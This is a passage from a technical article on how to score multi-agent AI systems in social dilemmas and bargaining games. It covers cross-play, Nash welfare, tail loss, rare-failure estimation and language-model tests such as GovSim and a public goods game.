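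Hughes and colleagues report that "huge amounts of collective resource are lost to fines" in Harvest. They could see this because they plotted apple consumption as well as collective return, which is ambiguous on its own. A group that eats 1,000 apples but loses 510 in reward to ten fines has a collective return of 490, the same as a peaceful group that eats 490 apples. The fines destroyed value in the first group, while the second may have depleted its resource and had fewer apples to eat later.

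The average return is easier to interpret when it falls below zero. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used a similar commons with seven agents and the same −1 and −50 penalties. Agents with an aversion to inequality ended with an average collective return of −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. About 38 hits per episode would produce that loss if no agent ate anything. Seven agents that stood still would have scored 0, so the negative return clearly shows that the agents did damage. It is less clear that this was mutual destruction in the strict sense, because an agent cannot guarantee itself 0 while six others can fire at it.

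Measures designed for sharing apples can also give misleading or undefined scores when returns are negative. Two drivers who crash in Chicken and get −10 each have a perfect equality score of 1. If only one yields, the payoffs of 1 and −1 add up to zero, and the equality score is undefined. Sustainability depends only on when agents receive positive rewards, so fines do not affect it directly. The peace score is based on time-outs, so a fine that leaves its target in play would not lower it.

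### Who pays for a high collective return

A group can provide a public good and still have free-riders. The most productive group of five agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Clean Up, a later version of Cleanup, collected 1,530 apples. One agent ate a third of these and cleaned almost nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing in the whole run. Collective return shows that somebody cleaned the river, but not how the agents divided the work or the apples.

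Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report the lowest return of any agent and Nash welfare, a measure based on the geometric mean of the returns. Nash welfare equals the average return if all agents earn the same, and falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing. In the group that collected 1,530 apples, the average return was about 300 but Nash welfare was 70. A second group collected about 12% fewer apples but shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Its Nash welfare was 270, the same as its average return.

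The first group would score higher on collective return and the second on Nash welfare. Developers often train many versions of an agent and keep the one with the best score, so the choice of measure affects which agents get built as well as how researchers describe them.

In the two apple games, Mohamed and colleagues treat negative returns as zero when they calculate Nash welfare, so an agent that loses 1,000 points counts the same as one that earns nothing. The measure is useful for finding agents that others have exploited, but it cannot show how large the losses from a destructive conflict were, whereas the lowest individual return can.

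Researchers can also measure the work directly. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) records how much time agents spend on productive labour and how evenly they share it. The evenness measure is 0 if one agent does all the work and 1 if all do the same amount. It would reveal free-riding even in a group whose public good is in perfect condition.

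### Agents that cooperate only with familiar partners

In self-play, researchers test an agent with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, they pair it with agents from separate training runs. An agent can do very well in self-play because it and its partners have settled on the same convention, and then fail in cross-play with an agent that learned a different one.

Stastny and colleagues tested whether this happens in bargaining problems, where each side prefers a different efficient agreement. They used two learning methods already known to produce cooperation. The first, LOLA, has an agent account for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent follows a plan that is best by some standard of collective welfare and punishes a partner that departs from it.

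Both methods did well with separately trained partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. They did worse in a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game and in a coin game with a similar conflict over who should benefit. Scores dropped slightly when separately trained agents followed the same standard of welfare, and sharply when they followed different ones. Stastny and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the best results in self-play, so the agents could cooperate well with a compatible partner.

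To compare games with different payoffs, they used a normalised score:

score = (welfare achieved − welfare after breakdown) / (best possible welfare − welfare after breakdown)

They calculate this for each standard of welfare in the experiment and keep the highest result, so agents get the maximum score for an outcome that is best by any of the standards. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the largest possible total payoff is 5 and a mismatch gives 0. If total payoff were the only standard, two agents that agreed on Bach half the time and otherwise mismatched would score 2.5/5, or 0.5.

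These are the cross-play scores of the tit-for-tat agents in the coin game with a conflict:

| First agent's standard | Second agent's standard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Largest total | 0.82 |
| Largest total | Total minus a penalty for inequality | 0.12 |
| Total minus a penalty for inequality | Largest total | 0.92 |
| Total minus a penalty for inequality | Total minus a penalty for inequality | 0.95 |

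The four pairings average 0.70, which looks like moderate success, but three do well and one fails almost completely. The average of the two mismatched pairings, 0.52, describes neither of them. These two likely differ because one player gains more than the other from the coins they collect together. The players come into conflict if the one who gains less expects compensation and its partner treats this as cheating. If the player who gains less is content with the largest total, it doesn't ask for compensation and this conflict doesn't arise.

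Agents that could switch between standards did better with strangers, scoring between 0.69 and 0.95 in this game. But a partner can exploit such agents by insisting on the standard it prefers.

In both bargaining games, a score of 0 means that the agents gained nothing from cooperating. In the coin game, for example, they punish each other by waiting, so nobody collects any coins, but nothing is destroyed. If the agents could also ruin each other and both end with −10, the score would depend on which outcome the researchers treated as breakdown. Suppose the score is based on total payoff and the largest possible total is 5. If breakdown still means a total of 0, ruin scores −20/5 = −4. If breakdown means ruin, then ruin scores 0 and failing to agree scores 20/25 = 0.8, which makes an ordinary bargaining failure look like a success.

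*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which both players lose by disagreeing. In its Bargaining Table game, two players each say who should get each of several disks. If they agree about a disk worth 10, one of them receives 10. If they disagree, both lose 2. Disagreement therefore leaves both worse off than if they hadn't played, unlike a breakdown that leaves them at 0. It still isn't mutual destruction in the strict sense, because either choice can end in disagreement, so neither player can guarantee itself more than −2.

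Stastny and colleagues also show theoretically that, under certain conditions, two agents that follow different standards and punish departures from them can end up punishing each other indefinitely. This result applies to more dangerous games. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the row player's harshest punishment is to insist on Bach and the column player's is to insist on Stravinsky, so both get 0. In Chicken, the harshest punishment is to drive on, and two drivers who punish each other both get −10. A test without destructive actions cannot show which of these outcomes a disagreement would lead to.

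Agents sometimes do better in cross-play than in self-play. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) paired language models in negotiations. When their goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8% of the best joint result, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The paper suggests that differences in behaviour help agents coordinate when their goals conflict. Evaluators therefore need to test for poor results with unfamiliar partners rather than assume a fixed penalty.

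### Whose return counts

Melting Pot, the best-known attempt to make tests with strangers routine, is a collection of more than 50 multi-agent environments and over 250 test scenarios. Under the protocol in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), researchers can train a "focal" population in an environment for as long as they like, then place some of its members among a "background" population of unfamiliar agents. The main score is the focal per-capita return, which leaves out the background agents' rewards.

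Agapiou and colleagues chose this score partly because it works in every environment, unlike collective return, which is always zero in games where one player's gain is another's loss. They acknowledge that the score does not reflect how the focal agents share their rewards.

Because the score leaves out the background agents, a high score can also reflect exploitation. In the Coins environment, each coin has the colour of one of the two players. A player gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In one scenario, the partner always leaves the focal agent's coins alone, and the focal agent gets the best score by taking every coin it can. Each coin of the partner's colour that it takes adds 1 to its score and reduces the pair's total by 1.

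In one Clean Up scenario, the focal agents join a population that cleans the river regardless of what the focal agents do. Their best response is to eat apples and never clean, which is efficient because the others already clean enough and leave most of the apples. But a high score in this scenario would not show that an agent contributes when its work is needed. Other scenarios do test this, for instance by adding agents that clean only if enough others do, so a researcher has to look at the scores for individual scenarios as well as their average.

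Agapiou and colleagues suggest recording the background population's per-capita return as a secondary measure. If it falls when the focal agents arrive, the focal agents may be causing harm that their own score leaves out. The background agents could serve as a rough stand-in for the people a deployed system would affect. In the Coins scenario, this measure would immediately show the exploitation.

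Normalisation also rescales the raw scores so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. This produced a misleading result in Coins. Random agents keep picking up their partners' coins and end with large negative returns. Agents that always defect usually end near zero, and mutual cooperation would give large positive returns. If, for example, random play returned −100, defection 0 and the best agent 20, defectors would score 100/120, or 0.83. All the agents that Agapiou and colleagues had trained appeared to do well, but the researchers found by watching them play that none had learned to cooperate.

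One terrible result at the bottom of the scale makes every mediocre result look good. A test for destructive conflict might produce such a mixture of disastrous and mediocre agents.

### Games with permanent damage

Melting Pot includes a version of Chicken whose rules soften the crash. Players collect "hawk" and "dove" resources before they meet, and the mix they hold determines how aggressively they play. Two pure hawks would get 0 each, while a dove gets at least 2, so the crash is below the security level. But the game pays each player the average result for its mix instead of drawing an outcome. If both players hold equal amounts of the two resources, a draw would give each player 3, 2, 5 or 0 with equal probability. Instead, each receives a guaranteed 2.5, which is above the security level. The one-in-four chance of a crash is therefore already averaged into the reward before anyone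 calculates an average return.

Even when crashes occur, the average return could be higher for the more dangerous pair. Two players that take turns being the hawk average 3.5 per meeting, and two that always play dove average 3. If the first pair crashes in one meeting out of ten and each player scores 0 in a crash, as in this game, the pair still averages 3.15. Its average would fall below 3 only if each player lost more than 1.5 points in a crash.

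The Territory environments come closer to a real war. Players claim walls by painting them, and once the paint has dried, each claimed wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step. Players can also fire a beam at walls and at each other, and two hits destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode. In one version, called Rooms, each player starts in its own room and could stay there in peace. Agapiou and colleagues warn that a greedy player who breaks into a neighbour's room can set off a wider conflict and cause "deadweight loss" for everyone, since players who leave to attack a neighbour leave their own rooms undefended.

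Average return reflects the destruction of walls much more than the elimination of players. Destroying a wall with 1,000 steps left removes the 10 points it would have yielded on average, so the collective return falls. When a player is eliminated, the survivors can take over its walls. Suppose that nine players each own ten walls and earn 0.1 per step. If one is eliminated and the others claim its walls, the group again earns 0.9 per step once the paint has dried. Divided by the original nine players, the average is still 0.1.

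Some scenarios even reward an agent for eliminating other players. In one, a single focal agent meets eight background players that never move or claim anything. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the focal agent can rationally claim every wall on the map if it has removed all potential rivals at the start. The background population's return would not show these eliminations, because players that claim no walls earn nothing whether they survive or not. To detect them, researchers would have to count the remaining players, much as Perolat and colleagues counted agents in time-out.

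### Scoring practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use many of the same games and measures. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) evaluates a commons game with Perolat's four measures. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which language models write the agents' policies, also uses four social measures, including sustainability and the time agents spend in play. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists social welfare and inequality alongside per-capita return as Melting Pot's measures. So reporting more than the average has become common in work on social dilemmas, though there is no single standard. *SocialJax* (2025) introduces a faster suite of nine social dilemma environments and gives the lack of standard evaluation protocols as one reason for building it.

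The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls multi-agent evaluation fragile and recommends reporting more than team return. It notes that a method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents or random starting point. Training partners also affect results. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they trained with a mixture of other learners and simple fixed strategies, but ended in mutual defection when they trained only against one other learner.

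Researchers now routinely test agents with unfamiliar partners in games where all players share the same reward. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), which has AI coding agents write policies for the cooperative games Hanabi and Yokai, uses cross-play return as the main score and self-play only as a check of basic competence. Normalising returns also remains common. For example, *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) scales its cross-play results from 0 to 1 on each map.

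The unfamiliar partners in these tests are often fairly similar to each other. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes the usual method of training several agents with the same algorithm from different random starting points. The agents may learn different conventions, such as which side to pass on, but they all have the same goal. This is a good test of whether agents can adapt to an unfamiliar partner, but it doesn't show what happens when the partner has a different idea of a fair deal or can retaliate by destroying something they both need.

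## Measuring rare and very large losses

In Clifton's version of Chicken, each driver's payoff from a crash is −10. Suppose it is −*X* instead and the other payoffs stay the same. By the same calculation as before, each driver dares (drives on) with probability 1/*X* in the equilibrium where both randomise, so they crash with probability 1/*X*². When only one dares, its gain of 1 cancels the other's loss of 1, so the average payoff comes entirely from crashes and equals −*X* × 1/*X*², or −1/*X*.

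| Cost of a crash to each driver | How often each dares | How often they crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.001 |

The average payoff rises as the crash gets worse, because the drivers become so careful that their expected loss falls. This is a real improvement for the drivers. But anyone who ranked the three games by average payoff would pick the one with the most destructive crash as the safest.

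Crashes may also hurt people outside the game. Suppose these outsiders lose 1,000 from a crash in the first game, a million in the second and a billion in the third. Their average loss per play rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, while the drivers' score keeps improving. The outsiders' average loss rises whenever their loss per crash grows faster than the square of the drivers' own loss. If it grows more slowly, the drivers' extra caution protects outsiders too. If only the outsiders' loss changes, the score stays the same because no driver's reward includes that loss.

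The pattern also depends on the drivers daring less often when a crash is worse. If they still dared one time in ten when a crash had a payoff of −1,000, their average payoff would be −10, which would make the danger obvious.

### Testing the wrong pairs

Learning agents may not stay at the equilibrium where both randomise. If one starts to dare slightly more often than 1/*X*, the other does best to swerve every time, and the first then does best to dare every time. If every trained pair settles into this pattern, there are no crashes in self-play, and the average payoff is 0 however long the test runs.

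Now suppose an evaluator re-pairs agents at random from a large number of such pairs. About a quarter of the new pairs will contain two agents that always dare, and these will crash. The average payoff falls to −2.5 if the crash payoff is −10, and to −250 if it is −1,000, so here the average gets worse as the crash gets worse.

An evaluator can easily detect this danger from average return once they test the right pairs. Eleven random pairings give a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, while a million episodes of self-play would show none. Repeating one pairing a million times wouldn't help either, because agents with fixed habits do the same thing every time. The chance of seeing a crash depends on the number of different pairings, which is missing from a paper that reports only its number of episodes.

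### How many tests it takes to see a crash

If a crash has probability *p* in each play, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent plays is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, *n* must be about 3/*p*. At the randomised equilibrium, that is about 300 plays for a crash loss of 10, about 30,000 for a loss of 100 and about 3 million for a loss of 1,000.

The same arithmetic gives the rule of three, a rule of thumb for tests in which nothing goes wrong. If an event does not happen in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. So 300 plays without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of about 1%, which is the actual rate in Clifton's version of the game.

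In a short test, the average payoff is almost always too high and occasionally far too low. For example, a test might consist of 1,000 plays of the game in which a crash has a payoff of −1,000. About 99.9% of such tests contain no crash and give an average of exactly 0. Nearly all the others contain one crash and give an average of −1, which is a thousand times worse than the true value.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found the same problem with a single agent. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The typical trained agent fell in about one episode in 110,000, so random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than it had been trained on, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. They also compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training. In random tests 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no way to tell which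 of those 36 was the most reliable.

Estimating a failure rate takes many more samples than observing one failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples, enough to produce about a hundred failures.

Rates this low matter because so many people use AI systems. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures. A crash rate of one in a million, the lowest in the table, would mean about a thousand crashes in a billion encounters.

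### When a few events contain most of the loss

In the game of Chicken, every crash causes the same loss, but real conflicts vary so much in size that even a long record can give a poor estimate of the average loss. Wars are the best-studied example. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 7,900 battle deaths for interstate wars since 1823 and 16.6 million for the Second World War, about 2,100 times the median.

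*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) summarises Clauset's 2018 analysis of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the death tolls fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−1.53</sup>. Under this law, about 30% of the wars that reach any given death toll above 7,000 also reach ten times that toll. Because the exponent is below 2, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of a sample does not converge as more wars are added. Clauset notes that if heights followed such a pattern and still averaged 1.7 metres, about 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

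The true average number of casualties in a war can't be infinite, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) build this limit into an analysis of 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They estimate that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record, since the record is unlikely to contain the worst wars that could happen.

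Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether the risk has changed. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6 years from 1823 to 1939 but only about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated histories in which wars began in the same years but had sizes drawn at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. By his estimate, the recent pattern would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

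Other researchers do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, model wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and conclude that the distribution most likely changed in 1950. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes that date as quite uncertain, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, detect changes as early as the first half of the 19th century. *Pi-Change* (2026) reanalyses the war data and puts the breaks at 1913 and 1946, but its method was set to favour dates near the start of each world war, which weakens the support it provides.

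Clauset's result shows that a moderate change in the risk would be hard to detect, not that the risk stayed the same. His critics' uncertainty about the date also suggests this. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new AI agent causes fewer catastrophic conflicts than an old one has a similar problem, usually with much less than 180 years of data. Nobody knows whether losses from conflicts between AI systems would follow the same distribution as losses from wars between states.

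The reason wars vary so much in size also matters for the design of tests. Clauset and colleagues studied how battle deaths changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. Fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Only the models that included this escalation could reproduce the sizes of the largest wars. The researchers had yearly figures for only a few wars between states, so they relied partly on the much larger number of civil wars.

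Escalation can raise the average loss far above the median. Suppose that the yearly loss in a conflict is equally likely to grow tenfold, stay the same or shrink to a tenth. After three such changes, the median loss is the same as at the start, but the average is about 51 times as large, and in one conflict in 27 the loss has grown a thousandfold. Games with a fixed loss for a crash and simulations that stop after the first exchange of attacks omit this effect.

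### Averages that leave out the worst runs

Some common statistics are designed to leave out extreme results. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning often train only three to ten copies of an agent for each task because training takes a lot of computation, and one unusually good or bad copy can distort the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom 25% of training runs and averages the rest.

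Each run's score is usually already an average over many episodes, so the interquartile mean drops whole runs rather than single bad episodes. If every run had the same number of crashes, the interquartile mean would still reflect them. But it can miss crashes that are so rare that only a few runs contain any. Suppose researchers train 20 pairs of agents and test each on 1,000 plays of Chicken with a crash cost of 100. At the randomised equilibrium, about two of the 20 runs will contain a crash. A run with one crash scores −0.1 and a run with none scores 0. The interquartile mean drops the five lowest runs, so in more than 99% of such tests it is exactly 0. The ordinary mean would be about −0.01, which is correct.

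The interquartile mean works well for what Agarwal and colleagues wanted, which was a reliable way to compare how well algorithms typically perform. Researchers still use it for this purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) adopts it because outliers can make an agent's typical performance look too good, and *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for learning curves and final scores. In a study of catastrophic conflict, however, the outliers may be what the researchers are looking for.

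Agarwal and colleagues also recommend two measures that include the bad runs. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible level, so a few disastrous runs still show at the low end. The optimality gap measures how far runs fall short of a chosen minimum, and good runs cannot offset bad ones. With a minimum of 0, the average gap in the example would be about 0.01. Both measures use each run's average, so neither can distinguish one terrible episode within a run from many slightly bad ones.

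### Worlds that start again

Most simulations begin each episode with a fresh environment. Uesato and colleagues, for example, draw a new starting position every time, which is sensible for measuring how often a humanoid falls. But if agents destroy something they would have needed later, it is restored in the next episode.

Suppose agents share a resource that yields 1 point per step, and each step carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a war that destroys it for good. In 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the agents would collect about 95% of the available points on average, because each new episode begins with the resource intact. In a single run of 100,000 steps, the same agents would average only about 10%, because nothing restores the resource after a war.

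Short episodes can also miss slow damage. In the earlier lake example, one extra tonne of fish pushed the stock past recovery only in the eighteenth season, so a ten-season test would count that tonne as a gain.

Researchers can run longer episodes, carry damage over from one episode to the next, or subtract the value of all the rewards that a permanent loss prevents. Each method requires them to decide how much of the future to count. A war at step 500 prevents 500 points of reward if the world ends at step 1,000 and 99,500 if it ends at step 100,000, and researchers can't tell from the simulation which end point is right.

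### Frequency, severity and tail loss

The simplest improvement is to report how often bargaining breaks down separately from how much is lost when it does. In the bargaining example, the average joint value is 96 out of 100 even though one dispute in five ends in war. If a test contains no breakdowns, the report should give an upper limit on the breakdown rate, such as "at most about 1%" after 300 plays. Researchers also have to define a breakdown before the test, or they may be tempted to explain away awkward cases.

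A simulation can measure how often a loss occurs in the situations it includes, but its designer assumes how large the loss is. If the designer of a Chicken game sets the loss from a crash at 10, a million plays cannot show whether a real crash would mean a loss of 10 or 1,000. The assumption also affects behaviour, because agents trained with a loss of 10 may learn to dare one time in ten and keep doing so where the loss is far larger. It is therefore worth testing the same trained agents with several loss sizes and reporting whether they become more careful as the loss grows.

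Tail loss reflects both the frequency and the severity of large losses, which an average over all cases can hide. A standard measure is conditional value at risk, the average loss in a chosen percentage of the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of all cases. If one AI system loses 2 in each of 1,000 disputes, and another loses 200 in ten disputes and nothing in the other 990, both lose 2 on average. In the worst 1% of disputes, the average loss is 2 for the first system and 200 for the second. In the worst 5%, the second system's average falls to 40, because that group includes the ten large losses and 40 disputes in which it lost nothing.

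The choice of share can decide the result, as the three versions of Chicken show. Here losses are averaged over the two drivers.

| Cost of a crash | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of plays | Average loss in the worst millionth of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Tail loss at 1%, like the average, makes the game with the worst crash look safest. Crashes in the second and third games are much rarer than one in a hundred, so the worst 1% of their plays are mostly harmless. Only the last column ranks the games by how bad a crash is.

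But estimating the last column directly would take many millions of plays. Even the 1% figure is based on only ten cases in a test of 1,000, and if losses are as uneven as in wars, one more case could change it greatly. A tail-loss figure is therefore of little use without the share of plays it covers and the number of cases used to calculate it.

### Outsiders and unfamiliar partners

Tail loss still leaves out anyone whose losses the simulation does not record. Agapiou and colleagues suggest tracking the background population's returns, which would help. They also propose measuring how equally those returns are distributed, to show whether new agents harm a few outsiders badly while barely changing the average.

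These measures cover only the outsiders that designers put into the simulation, and the designers also choose what those outsiders value. For example, a background agent that earns points for apples can lose apples, but it can't be poisoned or made homeless unless someone builds that in. Evaluators of a deployed system would need to estimate separately how a breakdown could affect people, because no multi-agent score can provide that estimate.

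Cross-play deals with the problem of testing the wrong pairs, but the number of pairings can exaggerate how varied the partners are. Ten training runs give 45 pairings but only ten independently trained sets of agents, and possibly none of them resembles the partners the agents will meet in use.

### Searching for failures on purpose

When random testing is too slow, evaluators can search for conditions that cause failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. Their final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network mainly on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. They then tested the final agents on the conditions that the network rated most likely to cause failure.

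| Task | Typical episodes to find a failure at random | Typical episodes with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a simulated car without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a simulated humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from about three days to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

Testing mostly dangerous situations makes failures look far too common, so evaluators must correct for this to estimate the true rate. In importance sampling, they test dangerous situations more often than those situations occur in normal use, then give each failure in them less weight. If a situation makes up 0.1% of normal use but half of the test, each failure in it counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a failure. Uesato and colleagues used this method to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three in 15,000 episodes, compared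 with 510,000 for random testing. They also used it to choose among the 50 saved versions, and the version they chose was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

The method works only if the final agent fails in ways related to those of its weaker predecessors. This may not hold in bargaining. A weak negotiator might cause a breakdown because it misreads an offer, and a strong one because it has committed itself to a threat. A search that learned from the weak negotiator's failures could miss the strong one's.

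Kim and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models that solve school mathematics problems, and found that failures cluster. In one type of problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By concentrating on such cases, they needed up to 156 times fewer samples than uniform testing. They also found that models with over 99.9% accuracy could differ 2.4-fold in how often they failed. If breakdowns in bargaining also cluster, for instance in disputes between equally strong agents, a similar reduction in samples might be possible. But each mathematics problem had a known answer and about 100,000 variants. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of models and problems with too few failures to study, so their results don't cover the very rarest failures.

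Evaluators can also extrapolate from a small set of tests to a larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each of several hundred queries produces a harmful response, even if the response is usually safe. They then use the ten riskiest queries to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. Across their tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. An evaluator could treat disputes the same way, replaying each one many times to estimate its chance of breakdown and then forecasting that chance for the worst dispute among thousands.

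The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as test queries. This assumption is harder to defend when the other side is an agent with its own goals, because a rival that gains from threats will look for situations where they work. Importance sampling has the same weakness, since its weights depend on how common each situation is in normal use.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding a failure and estimating its probability are separate tasks. A single war found in testing proves that war is possible and may be enough reason to stop a deployment, but finding none proves much less because the search may have missed the conditions that lead to war. Even a perfect search of a simulation can find only the kinds of destruction that the simulation's designers made possible.

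## What tests of language-model agents show about each failure

Unlike the learning agents in grid worlds, which start with no knowledge of fisheries, treaties or war, language models have been trained on a great deal of human writing about all three. Researchers can therefore describe a dispute to them in words, which makes much richer tests possible. However, changing the wording can change the result, and some models cost so much to run that a study may include only one game with them.

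### Overfishing in GovSim

The best-known test of free-riding is now mostly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced all those it covered. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested 15 language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the stock collapses for good. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic. Each model played each scenario five times, and each run lasted up to 12 simulated months.

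Together, the agents could catch 50 tonnes a month without harming the stock, or 120 tonnes each over the year. If they emptied the lake in the first month, they would average 20 tonnes each.

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average months it lasted | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
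| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The best survival rate was 53%. Average catch alone is enough to identify the worst groups, since agents that take everything at once get a total of 20. It is a much weaker guide to whether the better groups preserved the resource. GPT-4-turbo had a higher average than Claude 3 Opus but depleted the resource in one more run. Five cautious agents that each caught 5.5 tonnes every month would average 66, the same as GPT-4o, and would never deplete the resource.

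Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to poor foresight. The resource lasted significantly longer when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. These collapses are only partly free-riding, because an agent that can't foresee the effects of its catch isn't knowingly leaving others to bear them. More capable models should be better at avoiding this kind of collapse.

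A second experiment came closer to real free-riding. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, and then a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total fell from 66 to about 35. The equality score also fell, from 94 to 72, showing that some agents were now taking much more than others, which the average alone would not have shown.

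Later researchers have kept the simulation and changed what surrounds it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) uses the same five-agent set-up and 12-month limit. The fish double every month, so mistakes soon show, though such a short limit would miss slow damage in many other commons. If the agents catch 51 tonnes in the first month and try to catch 50 in every later one, the lake is empty in the seventh month.

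*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests teams of three and five agents built on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B. It combines GovSim's measures into one score that gives most weight to survival and restraint. This score is more sensitive to a collapse than average catch, but it still mixes several kinds of result.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is the successor most relevant to catastrophic losses, because its agents can starve. Five agents manage a fishery and can propose and vote on rules, which the simulation enforces. When fish were abundant, this self-government raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed everyone. The agents then have to decide who goes without, which is a bargaining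 problem as well as a commons problem. Average catch doesn't show how many agents starved, since a few survivors might be eating well.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, with ordinary language models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiply each group's contributions by 1.6 and divide the total equally among its members.

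Members of one group can also spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3. Each agent gets 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding choices (5 tokens or fewer) | Average payoff per round |
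|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
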